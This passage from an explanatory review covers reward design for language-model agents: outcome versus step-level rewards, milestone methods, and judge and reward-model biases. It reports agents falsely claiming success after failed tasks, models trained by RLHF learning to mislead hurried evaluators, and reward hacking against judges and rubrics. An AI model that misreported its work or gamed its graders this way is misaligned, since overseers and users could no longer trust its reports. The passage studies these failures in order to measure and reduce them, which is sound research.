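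This error is random, so the better action still comes out ahead on average over enough attempts, but each attempt takes time and computing power. Between 39 and 47 per cent of the attempts completed at least one subgoal and then failed the task. Wang and colleagues describe these as giving no learning signal, but that is true only when every attempt in the group fails. If another attempt succeeds, GRPO gives an attempt that completed some subgoals the same negative advantage as one that completed none.

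### Success without sound reasoning

The RAGEN experiments show what can happen when an agent trains mainly on task success over several turns. Wang and colleagues used four environments: a choice between two gambles with symbolic names (Bandit), the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, a walk across slippery ice (Frozen Lake), and a simulated online shop (WebShop). They trained 0.5-billion-parameter models on the first three and a 3-billion-parameter model on WebShop. Besides task success, the reward included a small penalty for malformed output, and the published Sokoban runs also show a penalty of about 0.1 per move.

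In Bandit and Sokoban, performance rose at first and then collapsed. At the start of Bandit training, the model compared what the names "Dragon" and "Phoenix" might imply about the two gambles. After 150 updates, it wrote nearly the same sentence every time, saying it would pick Dragon but giving no reason. Wang and colleagues call this pattern the Echo Trap. The rewards within a group often became more alike before the average reward fell, so developers can use this as a warning. Discarding the half of the tasks with the least varied rewards prevented the collapse in Frozen Lake under PPO, a related algorithm that also trains a second model, called a critic, to estimate the expected reward. WebShop training did not collapse, probably because the model did well there from the start.

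The models had to write down their reasoning before acting, and this reasoning got shorter during training. After 200 updates, it had fallen from 307 tokens to 90 in Sokoban and from 66 to 18 in Bandit. Removing the reasoning lowered success in Bandit from 100 to 81 per cent, but made almost no difference in Sokoban (21.5 against 20.7 per cent). The reward did little to preserve reasoning that did not help the model finish the task.

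In one successful Sokoban run, some of the model's reasoning did not match the board. The model wrote that it had reached the target and would now push the target, but it was standing below the box. Its first two moves ran into a wall, and the third pushed the box up beside the target. It then wrote that it would push "the box on the left", although the box was directly above it. It moved round to the other side of the box and pushed it onto the target. Rewarding this trajectory makes the false statements more probable along with the useful moves. This is a single example from small models, so it shows that the problem can occur, but not how often.

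A comparison with supervised training suggests that the model was capable of learning to solve Sokoban puzzles. When Wang and colleagues trained it to imitate solutions found by a search program, it solved 74.6 per cent of them, compared with 20.3 per cent under their best version of reinforcement learning. On Frozen Lake, where the ice moves the player at random, the figures were 23 and 21.8 per cent. Outcome-based training can only reinforce behaviour that the agent has already produced, and the Sokoban agent did not find the better strategy by itself.

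### Rewards along the way that keep the same best policy

One response is to award points for progress as well, but badly chosen points can change which behaviour earns the most reward. Suppose a shopping agent gets 1 for buying the right item and 0.5 each time it puts that item in the basket. Adding and removing the item three times earns 1.5, which is more than the reward for buying it. The boat that circled to collect the same items was in a similar loop.

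Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell gave a way to avoid this in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which estimates how promising the state is. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns an additional reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 1, if the potential is 0 with an empty basket and 0.5 with the right item in it, adding the item earns 0.5 and removing it costs 0.5. The loop earns nothing.

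To see why the best policy stays the same, add up the extra rewards over an attempt of T steps, each discounted by its time. Every intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, leaving only

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the designer sets the potential of every final state to zero, the shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent did. By the same argument, the expected total reward for taking an action in any later state s changes from Q(s, a) to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). This shifts the value of every available action by the same amount, so the order of the actions stays the same. Failed attempts must also end with a potential of zero. If they kept the potential of their last state, the agent might do better by stopping in a promising state than by risking the final step.

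In GRPO, shaping has no effect if a developer adds the extra rewards into one total per attempt, because every attempt at the task gains the same −Φ(s₀) and subtracting the group mean removes it. For shaping to matter, each action must get credit for the rewards that follow it. With γ = 1 and a single reward at the end, the action at step t then gets the outcome minus Φ(sₜ). If Φ is the chance of success and the attempt fails, an action taken when success was 80 per cent likely gets −0.8 and one taken when it was 10 per cent likely gets −0.1, so the blame falls mostly on actions taken while success was still likely.

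The theorem guarantees that the best policy stays the same, but training may not find it. A poor estimate of progress can slow learning, so a developer needs a good source for Φ or another way to score steps.

### Learning to score single steps

A step-level reward model predicts how good each step or intermediate state is. Having people label its training examples is expensive for long trajectories. In *AgentRM*, Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025) obtained labels from search instead. Their agent continued from an intermediate state several times, and the average final reward became that state's value. If three of four continuations succeed, its value is 0.75. The researchers built trees of such states in three environments and trained a model to predict the values.

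They used this model only to choose between finished attempts, not to train the agent. An agent based on Llama 3 8B made five attempts at each task, and the reward model picked one. The average score over nine sets of tasks was 61.5, compared with 54.7 for a reward model trained only on final results. A single attempt scored 52.7, and selection by an untrained language-model judge scored 52.1. On one set of planning problems, however, the step-level model lowered the score from 37.7 to 33.3.

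Training an agent on step-level scores is a harder test, because the agent can learn to exploit their errors. Zheng, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents*, made this comparison with agents that operate a phone by tapping and typing. They trained on AndroidWorld and also tested on MobileMiniWob++, a second benchmark of interface tasks:

| Success rate (%) | Before training | Outcome reward | Step-level reward |
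|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld, 3B model | 18.1 | 26.7 | 27.5 |
| AndroidWorld, 7B model | 32.8 | 39.7 | 36.2 |
| MobileMiniWob++, 3B model | 52.1 | 55.6 | 54.3 |
| MobileMiniWob++, 7B model | 57.6 | 51.1 | 58.8 |

Each reward does better in two of the four comparisons. Zheng and colleagues warn that step-level scoring can fail to distinguish correct actions from useful ones. An agent that opens a menu, scrolls through it and closes it has performed three valid actions but is no closer to finishing the task. If each action scores well, training can lead the agent to take valid actions that make no progress.

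Another limitation of step labels derived from outcomes is that they locate the source of a score more precisely without correcting the score. In the unchecked refund, skipping the lookup did not lower the final reward, so averaging the results of many continuations would not lower the value of that step either. Dividing up a judge's verdict has the same limitation. *Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) calculates how strongly each token in an answer affected the judge's decision and shares out the reward in proportion. This improved scores on medical and scientific questions, but any wording that influenced the judge improperly would also receive credit.

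### Turn-level credit with the answer in hand

A conversation may not contain enough information to show whether a turn was useful. *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that writes a Python function for a collaborator, played by another language model. The opening request omits important details, so the agent has to ask for them. It has ten rounds, and succeeds if its final code passes all ten hidden tests. If the reference solution treats empty lists as a special case, then asking about them was useful. A critic with access to the reference solution can recognise this instead of having to guess from the conversation alone.

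SWEET-RL trains such a critic without labels for individual turns. The critic scores each turn in two conversations about the same task and learns to give a higher total to the conversation that earned the higher final reward, using the Bradley–Terry formula that reward models use for human preferences. To train the agent, SWEET-RL then generates 16 candidate responses for each turn, and the critic ranks them. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse responses, makes a response from the top half more probable relative to one from the bottom half. The agent itself never receives the reference solution.

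The programming results for Llama 3.1 8B show which parts mattered:

| Training | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 22.4 |
| Imitating successful conversations | 28.2 |
| DPO on whole conversations, using outcomes only | 34.4 |
| SWEET-RL | 40.4 |
| SWEET-RL, critic without the reference solution | 31.2 |
| SWEET-RL, turn scores not divided by length | 3.6 |

The method gains 6 points over using outcomes alone, but does worse than outcomes alone without the reference solution. The benefit here therefore came from better information, not from scoring each turn. The last row shows that a learned reward can be fragile. The critic normally averages its score over the tokens in a turn. When Zhou and colleagues used the sum instead, the agent wrote shorter and shorter responses until it could hardly complete any task.

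The method also improved web-page design, raising the agent's win rate against GPT-4o from 42.8 to 48.2 per cent. With the larger Llama 3.1 70B, it beat outcome-only DPO on programming by 3.8 points. However, the critic needs a fair amount of data. With only 3,000 training conversations, SWEET-RL did worse than the outcome-only method. The critic also needs a reference solution or similar information for each training task, which many agent tasks lack.

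### Milestones

Milestones are intermediate results that an agent can reach even in a failed attempt. Their labels can come from the environment, a language model that reads successful attempts, or statistics over a group of attempts.

BEACON, a method from Wang and colleagues, uses a program to detect changes in the environment, such as picking up an object or reaching a product page, and divides the trajectory at each of these milestones. Actions before a milestone share in its reward, and the share shrinks by 5 per cent with each step further back, so an action three steps before the milestone gets 0.95³, or 86 per cent, of the reward. Actions after the last milestone get none. BEACON then compares actions only between attempts that reached the same milestone, and adds the result to the usual GRPO advantage. As a result, if an agent finds and heats the pan but puts it in the wrong cupboard,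 the final mistake has less effect on the credit for finding it. On the longest ALFWorld tasks, the 1.5-billion-parameter model succeeded 92.9 per cent of the time with BEACON, compared with 53.5 per cent with GRPO.

Zheng and colleagues instead have a language model read a successful attempt and list its checkpoints, such as "Search button clicked". A second model compares the agent's later actions with the next checkpoint. On AndroidWorld, the 7B model succeeded on 44.0 per cent of tasks with this method and 39.7 per cent with outcome reward. For the 3B model, the rates were 31.0 and 26.7 per cent. They also report that success on hard tasks was 14.3 per cent before training, 9.5 per cent with outcome reward and 19.0 per cent with their method. These figures match 3, 2 and 4 successes in 21 tasks, so they are weak evidence about long tasks.

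The scheme partly protects against pointless milestones. The agent has to reach them in order, and their weight shrinks during training, which shifts the emphasis back to the final result. The language model also revises the list when the agent finds a better route. If the agent learns to use a search bar, a fixed list would keep rewarding it for scrolling. One weakness is that every step in a failed attempt gets a base reward equal to the share of milestones reached, including steps the agent took after getting stuck.

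*MileGPO* (Qian, Wu and colleagues, 2026) finds milestones without a detector or a language model. It combines a group's attempts into a map of the states visited and treats states on successful attempts as possible milestones. It builds on GraphGPO, which already gives credit based on each state's distance from success. Adding equally weighted milestones to GraphGPO lowered success on unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks from 91.5 to 89.7 per cent. A successful agent may have opened an empty drawer before finding the pan, and rewarding that step as progress teaches it to open the drawer again.

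The full method reached 94.6 per cent. It gives more weight to a state if the attempts that reached it succeeded more often than the group average, and checks whether entering the state brought the agent closer to the goal or worked better than the alternatives from the same point. Like potential-based shaping, it rewards movement towards a milestone, but it ignores movement away from one. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged does not apply to their method.

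The size of these gains depends heavily on the baseline. Both studies report success rates for methods applied to the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5:

| Method | ALFWorld, BEACON study | ALFWorld, MileGPO study | WebShop, BEACON study | WebShop, MileGPO study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 72.8 | 77.9 | 56.8 | 71.4 |
| GiGPO, which compares actions from recurring states | 86.1 | 90.2 | 65.0 | 76.2 |
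| GraphGPO | – | 91.5 | – | 74.8 |
| BEACON | 91.4 | – | 75.6 | – |
| MileGPO | – | 94.6 | – | 78.6 |

On WebShop, BEACON leads GRPO by almost 19 points in its own study, but by only about 4 points against the GRPO figure that Qian and colleagues took from the GraphGPO paper. Test conditions may differ, so neither comparison is decisive. Training length could explain part of the difference, since Qian and colleagues found that earlier runs of GiGPO and GraphGPO had stopped before performance levelled off. Their own WebShop gain is also uncertain, because they measured 74.8 per cent for GraphGPO, while the GraphGPO paper reported 78.7, slightly above MileGPO's score. There is good evidence that milestones help on long tasks, but the largest published gains probably overstate how much.

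### The case for rewarding only the outcome

DeepSeek tried step-level reward models while developing its reasoning model R1 but did not adopt them. Its 2025 report explains that steps in general reasoning are hard to define and that it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels were not good enough, and human labels do not scale. A learned reward model also invites reward hacking and needs retraining, which complicates the training process. DeepSeek still considered such models useful for ranking finished answers, which is how Xia and colleagues used theirs. R1 was trained mainly on mathematics, code and other reasoning problems, so these findings may not apply to agents, but the step-level results on AndroidWorld suggest that agents face similar difficulties.

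An outcome reward also lets the agent choose how to complete the task. A developer who rewards particular steps has to know in advance which ones are useful, or keep revising the list. Unless these step rewards are potential-based, they can make a worse policy score higher than the best one.

Training on outcomes alone has greatly improved small agents. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model completed 4.1 per cent of ALFWorld tasks before training and 73 to 78 per cent after GRPO, depending on the study. With prompting alone, the much larger GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 48 and 60 per cent. However, gains on the training benchmark do not always carry over to other benchmarks. Outcome training improved the 7B phone agent on AndroidWorld but lowered its success on MobileMiniWob++ from 57.6 to 51.1 per cent.

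Dense rewards also seem to matter less for stronger models. BEACON's lead over GRPO shrinks on all three benchmarks when the model grows from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters: from 18.6 to 16.9 points on ALFWorld, from 18.8 to 13.6 on WebShop, and from 24.2 to 15.2 on ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments. One likely reason is that a stronger model succeeds more often. If its success rate on a task rises from 2 to 20 per cent, the share of groups of 8 attempts without a success falls from 85 to 17 per cent. Developers can also lower this share by choosing tasks of moderate difficulty or by first training the model on worked solutions.

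Developers of the leading commercial agents of 2026 publish little about the rewards they use, so it is less clear how much of those agents' progress came from outcome rewards alone. The controlled comparisons here used open models, most with 8 billion parameters or fewer, on tasks of at most a few dozen steps.

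## Why do raters and judges reward the way a report reads?

When no program can check a result, a person or a model has to judge it. Reading an agent's report takes seconds, but checking it can mean querying a database, running code or reading a long document. Graders who skip the check still have to give a verdict, so they rely on how the report reads. The resulting grading errors exist before anyone trains a model on the grades, although training can enlarge them.

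### How preferences become a reward

To build a reward model, developers usually take a language model and add an output that gives a single number for each response. They then fit it to raters' choices between pairs of responses, using the Bradley–Terry formula for the probability P of each choice. Training minimises the loss

L = −log P(chosen preferred to rejected) = log(1 + e^−(r(chosen) − r(rejected)))

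The loss is close to zero when the chosen response scores far above the rejected one, and large when it scores far below. Each update raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's. The change is larger when the model had predicted the opposite choice, but it does not depend on why the rater made the choice.

Suppose that raters compare a polished wrong answer with a plain right one. In 30 per cent of comparisons they can check the work, and they choose the right answer. In the rest they pick the more polished answer, so the wrong answer wins 70 per cent of the time. The loss is smallest when the predicted probability matches that rate, which gives

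r(polished, wrong) − r(plain, right) = ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85

Collecting more comparisons does not help, because the raters who cannot check the answers all err in the same direction. If they chose at random between the two answers, the right one would win 65 per cent of the time and lead by 0.62. Shared errors can reverse the gap between good and bad answers, whereas random errors only shrink it. In this example, the right answer leads only if raters can check more than half of the comparisons.

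The usual test of a reward model would not reveal the problem. Developers measure how often the model agrees with raters on comparisons not used in training, and *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) puts typical agreement at 60 to 75 per cent. On the pairs in the example, a model that always favours polish would agree with the raters 70 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for a model that always favours the right answer. A developer using this test to choose between them would therefore keep the model that favours polish.

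Real data is less extreme, since the better-presented answer is often also the better answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out that some of the correlation between length and reward reflects real information. A reward model that ignored length completely could therefore lose a useful clue.

### Length, formatting and confidence

Researchers measure the effect of style by changing how a response is presented while keeping its correctness fixed. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) did this in *One Bias After Another* with five reward models, four of them recent and near the top of a leaderboard. For school mathematics problems, they paired a wrong answer with a right one of similar length, about 170 words, and then with a version of the right answer padded to about 480 words. The older model did no better than chance when the lengths were similar but usually chose the right answer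 once it was padded, which suggests it was responding to length. Several newer models did worse with the padded version and sometimes preferred the shorter, wrong answer. Their developers had selected training data to remove a preference for long answers, and apparently overcorrected.

Confidence had a more uniform effect. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to right answers lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6 per cent on average. When both answers were wrong, all five models preferred the one without the hedge. If the user had suggested a wrong answer, the models also favoured it 24 to 63 per cent of the time on questions they could otherwise get right.

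Fein and colleagues reduced the length and confidence effects by removing a single direction from each reward model's activations, with little change in accuracy on a general benchmark. The same method failed for the bias towards agreeing with the user, because it also made the models less likely to agree with users who were right. Removing a bias also does not always improve the choice of answers much. When the models picked from 64 answers to each mathematics problem, removing the length effect raised average accuracy only from 62.1 to 62.8 per cent.

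Prompted judges show similar effects. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, took pairs of responses for which people had recorded a preference. A language model rewrote the worse response to be, for example, longer or more assertive, and removed the same feature from the better one. The researchers then counted how many of a grader's correct verdicts became wrong. Some of their results are:

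| Grader | Length | Formatting | Assertiveness | Accuracy before rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, judge | 66% | 41% | 35% | 69% |
| Prometheus 7B, model trained to judge | 51% | 53% | 68% | 66% |
| o4-mini, judge | 31% | 14% | 10% | 84% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judge | 11% | 22% | 6% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct RB2, reward model | 38% | 35% | 21% | 83% |
| Skywork V2 Llama 3.1 8B, reward model | 16% | 20% | 6% | 83% |

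The two reward models are equally accurate on the original pairs, but the first is far more sensitive to style. Strong general models made better judges than small models trained specifically to judge.

The percentages count only verdicts that got worse. Across all twelve biases in the benchmark, which also include response order and cues about gender and race, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reversed 384 correct verdicts but corrected 291 wrong ones, so its accuracy fell by only about 2 percentage points. GPT-3.5 Turbo reversed 1,087 and corrected 118, a fall of about 22 points. These net figures may be too favourable because, for most kinds of alteration, the researchers discarded any pair for which Gemini 2.5 Pro no longer chose the better response. The judges date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

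It is less clear how closely language-model judges share people's preferences. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that these judges penalise expressions of uncertainty but people do not. If that finding holds, developers cannot assume that a judge's preference for confident wording comes from human raters.

### Separating style from quality in public rankings

Chatbot Arena, a public website now called Arena, shows users answers from two models and ranks models by users' votes for the better answer. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) asked why the small model GPT-4o-mini did so well in this ranking and Claude did so badly. When the team controlled for length and Markdown formatting, such as headings and bold text, the order of the models changed.

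Statistical style control adds a term to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γd))

Here β is a model's strength, d is the difference in style between the two answers, and γ is the effect of that difference on votes. If there are several style features, such as length and number of headings, each feature has its own d and γ. The fit can separate β from γ because the same model's answers vary in style. If models win more often when their answers are longer, γ for length is positive, and the β values exclude that advantage.

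Suppose that model A beats model B in 60 per cent of votes, so its log-odds of winning are ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41. Its answers are 200 words longer than B's, and across all the votes each additional 100 words adds 0.15 to the log-odds. Length then accounts for 0.30 of the 0.41, and the remaining 0.11 corresponds to a win rate of about 53 per cent for answers of equal length.

Other rankings make similar corrections. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) corrects for answer length in a benchmark where GPT-4 Turbo compares answers to 805 instructions. The original version did not control for length because its developers found similar biases in people. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes controls for length, Markdown and the time an answer takes to load. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* adds controls for the number of emojis and how positive or negative the tone is.

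This evidence comes from observed votes, not from experiments that change style alone. Arena acknowledges that a positive tone may go with better answers. If long answers win because they explain more, controlling for length removes credit they deserve. The correction also covers only features that someone has measured, so it can miss a false statement that a refund has gone through, which need not add any length or formatting. Longer answers have an advantage on average, but people sometimes prefer shorter ones. *BiasReducer* (2026) built a test for reward models from Arena votes in which people rejected an answer that was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and at least as heavily formatted.

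### Agents that report success after failing

An agent's confident report can hide that it never did the work. Advani measured how often this happens and whether judges notice. The larger of Advani's two collections has 9,876 trajectories from eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, taken from the public leaderboard of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The benchmark's program scored 1,730 of them as failures. Advani sorted these by searching the agent's closing message for two sets of phrases. Phrases such as "successfully" and "has been" marked a claim of success, while "I cannot" or a transfer to a person marked an honest failure. Messages that matched both sets or neither counted as ambiguous.

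| Domain | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| All | 1,730 | 36% | 44% | 21% |

The agents reported between 13 per cent (GPT-5.2) and 79 per cent (Qwen3-Max-Thinking) of their failures as successes. The Qwen model writes out its reasoning before it answers, but in these runs it tended to argue that the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

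In telecom tasks, the simulated customer can independently check the system's state, which may discourage false claims or expose them before the conversation ends. But this is one domain with only 15 false successes, and Advani does not claim that the customer's access caused the low rate. The search phrases may also suit refunds and bookings better than repairing a phone connection.

A person read 200 of the sorted trajectories and agreed with the labels on 91.5 per cent of them. That supports the two main categories, but the sample left out ambiguous cases. A trajectory also counts as a false success if the closing message claims success and the task as a whole gets a failing score, whether or not the claim itself is false. An agent that cancelled one booking as asked but mishandled another could truthfully write "your booking has been cancelled" and still be labelled a false success. An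 agent that did everything correctly could get the same label if the task's answer key was wrong.

The second collection does not rely on text patterns. In AppWorld, agents operate simulated apps for email, payments, music and shopping, and can record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish. Advani excluded two agent designs that never recorded a failure, along with runs that stopped without recording anything. That left 1,879 failed trajectories from four older models, such as GPT-4o. The agents had recorded success in 1,425 of these, or 75.8 per cent. If the 1,042 excluded runs by the same two designs also count as failures, the share drops to about 49 per cent. Either way, about 71 per cent of the 2,014 successes these agents recorded were false.

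### Why the judges missed it

Advani then gave τ²-bench trajectories to five language-model judges and asked them whether the agent had completed the task. Advani used AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well their answers separated false successes from real ones. Here, AUROC is the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more likely to have failed than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

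| Judge | Whole trajectory | Closing message removed | Whole trajectory and task specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.57 | 0.55 | – |
| o3-mini | 0.48 | 0.55 | – |

Other prompts, including a checklist and an instruction to go through the trajectory turn by turn, did no better, and no result exceeded 0.65. The specification in the last column listed the expected actions, which the agent never saw. When the prompt included the closing message, adding the specification raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 0.576 to 0.632, so it may have helped a little. Advani concludes that the judges had enough information and failed to use it, because Sonnet scored 0.640 without the specification, but the prompt for that score also left out the closing message. Each comparison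 used only about 200 trajectories, too few to be sure.

Confident language explains part of the failure. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of the judges rated runs with a confident closing message 0.27 to 0.36 less likely to have failed than runs in which the agent admitted failure. Some of that difference is reasonable, because an admission is good evidence of failure. In a small experiment that better isolates the effect, GPT-4o rewrote the closing messages of failed runs in which the agent had admitted failure. The new messages confidently reported success, and the tool calls were unchanged. Two judges, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each changed their verdict on 11 of 45 trajectories, about a quarter, so a confident ending alone can mislead a judge. Confident language cannot be the whole explanation, because the judges still did poorly when they never saw the closing message. They also failed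 to work out from the tool results that something was missing or wrong.

The best judge's score of 0.54 on AppWorld is weak evidence against judges. All 200 runs had failed, and the score measured how well a judge separated false successes from honest failures. A judge that correctly marked every run as a failure, with equal confidence, would have scored 0.5.

Advani's alternative is a simple text detector that learns which words and word pairs are more common in false successes than in real ones. On τ²-bench tasks not seen in training, it reached an AUROC of about 0.83. Reviewing the tenth of trajectories that the detector ranked most suspicious would catch 72 per cent of the false successes, compared with 13 per cent using the best judge. Half of the flagged trajectories would be false alarms.

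The labels give this detector an advantage because every false success contains one of the phrases used for labelling, while a real success need not. Hiding the detector's 30 most useful terms hardly changed its score, which suggests that it also uses other clues. However, the same tasks appeared in training and testing in that check, so the detector could have learned to recognise tasks that agents often fail. Training it on airline conversations and testing it on retail ones, or the reverse, lowered its AUROC to between 0.66 and 0.70. The simplest version recovered to 0.83 with 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain. The confident rewrites also misled the detector, changing its classification in 10 of 50 cases.

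A similar detector that used the sequence of tool calls reached 0.95 on AppWorld. It separated false successes from failures the agent reported, which the agent's own status report already does, so the result is weak evidence of how well the detector would find failures in practice.

### Human evaluators with limited time

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence that people make the same mistake. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually means training a model against a reward model fitted to human preferences. The researchers applied it to small models and had people grade answers from before and after training. For reading comprehension, 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens. For programming, 10 students had ten minutes to judge a program and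 could run their own tests. The researchers rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, which they chose to imitate the few simple tests that evaluators had written in a pilot.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
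| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed. After training, the reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often. The programming model's wrong programs were harder to read, and some passed every test an evaluator wrote. The evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones, so lack of effort does not explain the result.

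Later work casts doubt on the size of these effects. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that training had cut the reading passages so short that 86 to 88 per cent of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models received no passage, so they could reward a plausible argument but could not check whether it was true. Training also cut short about a third of the programming problems.

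Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading experiment with the general reward model, but gave both models the whole passage. They also used a newer model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, whereas it had stayed near 50 in the original. When they kept the newer model but removed the passages, accuracy remained close to chance, so most of the gain came from access to the passage. They did not repeat the human evaluation or test the other two set-ups. The original study still shows that hurried people approved many persuasive wrong answers, but it is poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF produces them.

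### When judges grade substance well

The repeated reading experiment also shows that a reward model fitted to general human preferences can reward correct answers when it has the relevant text. Asking the judge a narrower question may also help. Cao and colleagues gave GPT-5 the correct answer and asked it to look for specific kinds of violation, and people confirmed most of its findings. Advani's judges had similar information in one test but had to decide whether the whole task was complete. The comparison is imperfect because the judges were different models and GPT-5 may have missed some violations.

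*Style Over Substance* (2025) tests this more directly. When answers received a single overall grade, those with factual errors scored higher than those that were too short or contained grammatical errors. Grading each quality separately significantly improved language models' evaluations, especially of factual accuracy. It did not significantly improve crowd workers' evaluations, perhaps because a separate question about accuracy does not give them the time or knowledge to check it. For agents, the facts to check are often in a database, which a judge can consult only if it has the tools.

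## What happens when a model is trained against a judge or a rubric?

Training a model against a grader makes high-scoring answers more common, including those that score well only because of a grading error. The grader's average error can therefore grow even if the grader stays the same. Developers need to know how long they can train a model against a grader before higher scores no longer mean better answers.

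### The rise and fall of the true score

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurement in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting human judgments at every stage would have cost too much, so they treated the scores of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices. They then optimised answers against a proxy and checked them with the gold model.

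They used reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, in which an unchanged policy generates n answers to a prompt and the proxy selects the one it scores highest. With both methods, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest. Among 100, it scored a description of a tornado highest. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90 between the two, but the gold score dropped from 0.48 to −0.34. Results for single questions are noisy, and the top answer among 30,000, a description of a pothole, got a good gold score again. Averages over many questions follow a smooth curve.

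Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when the optimised and original policies give the same answers with the same probabilities and grows as they differ. Let d be its square root. The gold score R then follows

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where R is 0 for the original policy, α sets the early gains, and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors cancel them. The best-of-n curve has slope α − 2βd, so it peaks at d = α/2β with a height of α²/4β. For illustration, let α = 1 and β = 0.2. The peak is at d = 2.5, where the gold score is 1.25. Since best-of-n has a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, this corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers. Choosing from 60,000 lowers the gold score to 1.16, and beyond d = 5 the chosen answer is worse on average than a random one. The curve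 for reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1).

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, which makes the peak higher and later. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the experiment produced no explicit formula for the effect of data. A policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion. Penalising the policy for moving away from the original had the same effect as stopping early and did not raise the peak, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

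Because the gold score is itself a model's output, the experiment captures only the proxy's errors in copying it and leaves out any errors that the gold model learned from human raters. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences as the ground truth and reports a similar rise and fall for methods such as DPO, which need no separate reward model.

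### Using a rubric as the reward

A rubric replaces one overall grade with many specific questions, which should leave less room for error. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether this prevents the problem. For each criterion k with weight w_k, the judge returns g_k = 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. The reward is

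R = [ Σ w_k g_k (over criteria with w_k > 0) + Σ |w_k| (1 − g_k) (over criteria with w_k < 0) ] / Σ |w_k|

A negative weight marks something undesirable, and the response earns those points by avoiding it. The result is always between 0 and 1.

The refund rubric gives 5 points for confirming eligibility, 3 for the correct amount and 2 for courtesy. If we add a criterion with weight −5 for claiming an action that never happened, an agent earns 5 points for avoiding such claims, and the maximum becomes 15. An agent that skips the eligibility check and politely claims to have refunded the right amount, when it issued no refund, should get (3 + 2 + 0) / 15 = 0.33. If the judge misses the false claim, the agent gets (3 + 2 + 5) / 15 = 0.67, so this error doubles the reward.

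Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science questions, each with its own rubric. For each subject, they did one run with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, which costs much more to run. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers against the same rubrics, but its grades were not used in training.

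Every 25 updates, the researchers examined the criteria that the training judge had newly credited. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these criteria that all three panel members reject. If the judge newly credits criteria worth 20 points and all three panel members reject criteria worth 13 of those points, the rate is 65 per cent.

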